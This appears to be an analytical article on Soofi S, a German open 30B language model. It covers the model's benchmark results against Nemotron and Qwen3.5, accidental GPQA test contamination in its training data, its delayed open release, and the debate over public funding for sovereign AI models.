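Soofi S outperforms the fully open models in both languages but trails Qwen3.5, a Chinese model of similar size, in both. The comparison includes no closed commercial model, so it doesn't measure how far Soofi S is from the best systems.

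The most informative comparison for Soofi S is with Nemotron 3 Nano, because the two models have the same design and differ mainly in their data. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher on the German average and 15.1 points higher on a test of German language proficiency, without any loss in the English average. The extra German text evidently helped, but it did less for difficult mathematics in German, where Soofi S scored 56.0, Nemotron 58.1 and Qwen3.5 76.5.

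Soofi S leads on several standard programming tests, but on LBPP, a test designed to keep its questions out of training data, it scored 31.0, behind Nemotron (38.1) and Qwen3.5 (32.4). Soofi S's training data included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, so familiarity with the usual question types may explain part of its lead on the standard tests.

Some real test questions also got into the data. The team's program was meant to collect only practice questions, which it identified by the label "train". But the science test GPQA has no practice questions, and its entire test set carries that label. Outsiders found paraphrased GPQA questions in the published dataset soon after its release. During training, the model's score on the hardest part of GPQA had risen from 32.3 to 43.4, a gain that looked no different from its gains on other tests.

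The team removed GPQA from the evaluation and recalculated the averages for every model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) still shows the original averages, 70.1 for English and 79.1 for German. The new ones are higher only because the mix of tests changed. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS argued that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public. He is right, though the team should have caught the error first. Ellamind confirmed the results with test data it had kept secret, but it belongs to the consortium, so this wasn't an independent check.

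### A release still in preparation

The consortium announced Soofi S in June 2026 and published its technical report in July. In August Soofi described the model on its download page as a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release". The consortium promised a final version that anyone could download without asking for access, under a permissive licence. In September Bienert told Ermisch that the general release was in preparation, but there was no sign of it by early December.

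Test partners could also try one version designed to follow instructions and two designed to reason step by step. The base model has no safety training, and the consortium advises against using it directly as an assistant.

Droste and colleagues state that Soofi S meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows developers to describe training data that they can't share. A stricter European proposal requires every token to be free to redistribute, and Soofi S fails it because of the Genios archive, which makes up 1.3% of the first phase. Others could rebuild about 99% of the training mixture. The delay matters more than it would for a commercial product because openness is one of the project's main selling points.

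Plans for a larger model are uncertain. The Decoder reported in July that Soofi L was already in training. But in September, Ermisch wrote that the consortium would work on larger models if the project continued, which suggests funding for them was not secure.

### The case for public models, and the objections

Bienert's main argument, as he told Ermisch, is that "we are becoming economically and politically dependent, and this is dangerous." His example was from June 2026, when an American authority blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight for companies outside the United States. He called this a risk that companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure had to take seriously. Users of American services also store sensitive data in outside computing centres and have little say over prices. In the press release that DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial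 AI in Europe* reproduces, he also said that whoever controls foundation models controls a central part of future digital value creation.

He justifies public money by arguing that Germany has the talent and the theory but needs projects like SOOFI to turn them into something practical.

The Claude example is a good reason to have a model that runs on one's own computers, but not necessarily a German one. As Ermisch points out, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek already offer models for download, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has saved. The project responds that these companies don't disclose their training data, so users can't tell what may have been censored. Bienert says that SOOFI publishes the data needed to recreate its model. This is a fair answer for a public authority that has to audit its software, but it doesn't distinguish Soofi S from Apertus and Olmo 3,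 which are also fully open. The reason to choose Soofi S over those two is its better German. A company that cares only about performance would still have reason to choose Qwen3.5.

Private German firms are also building models. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha presented Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). This weakens the claim that such models need public money. But Aleph Alpha had recently agreed to form a transatlantic company with Cohere, a Canadian AI firm, and control of an openly licensed model can't pass to a new owner in the same way.

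The budget is an obvious weakness. In 2023 the association objected to spreading federal money thinly and asked for a few large projects, and €20 million is not a large project in this field. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Telekom alone is spending nearly €250 million to double the number of chips at its Munich site. The consortium has responded by aiming for less. Droste and colleagues present Soofi S as a test of how much a team can achieve by concentrating on two languages and low running costs. The results are good on that narrower goal, but they don't show that Germany could match the leading laboratories with budgets of this size.

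Other critics thought that the consortium had wasted computing power. The "Chinchilla" rule, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Soofi S had more than 800, or over 8,000 if only the active parameters count. Fromm replied in The Decoder that the rule doesn't carry over to mixtures of experts and that Nvidia had trained its own models on up to 25 trillion tokens. The rule is also designed only to get the best model from a given training budget, so it leaves out the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. If many companies use a model, as intended here, training a smaller one for longer can save more computing power in use than the extra training takes.

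Demand is the hardest point to settle. Bernhard reports that Telekom's Munich site is sold out, but that the company's chief executive, Tim Höttges, expects too little use of the much larger "gigafactories" in the EU's tender. Both points concern computing power, which customers can use for any model, including American ones. Ermisch reports that companies and organisations were eager for trial access to Soofi S itself. The consortium was still looking for firms to test the model on technical documents, programming and AI agents, according to its website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*. Interest in a free trial is weak evidence of demand, and the project has not yet published results from these tests or named a company that relies on the model in daily work.
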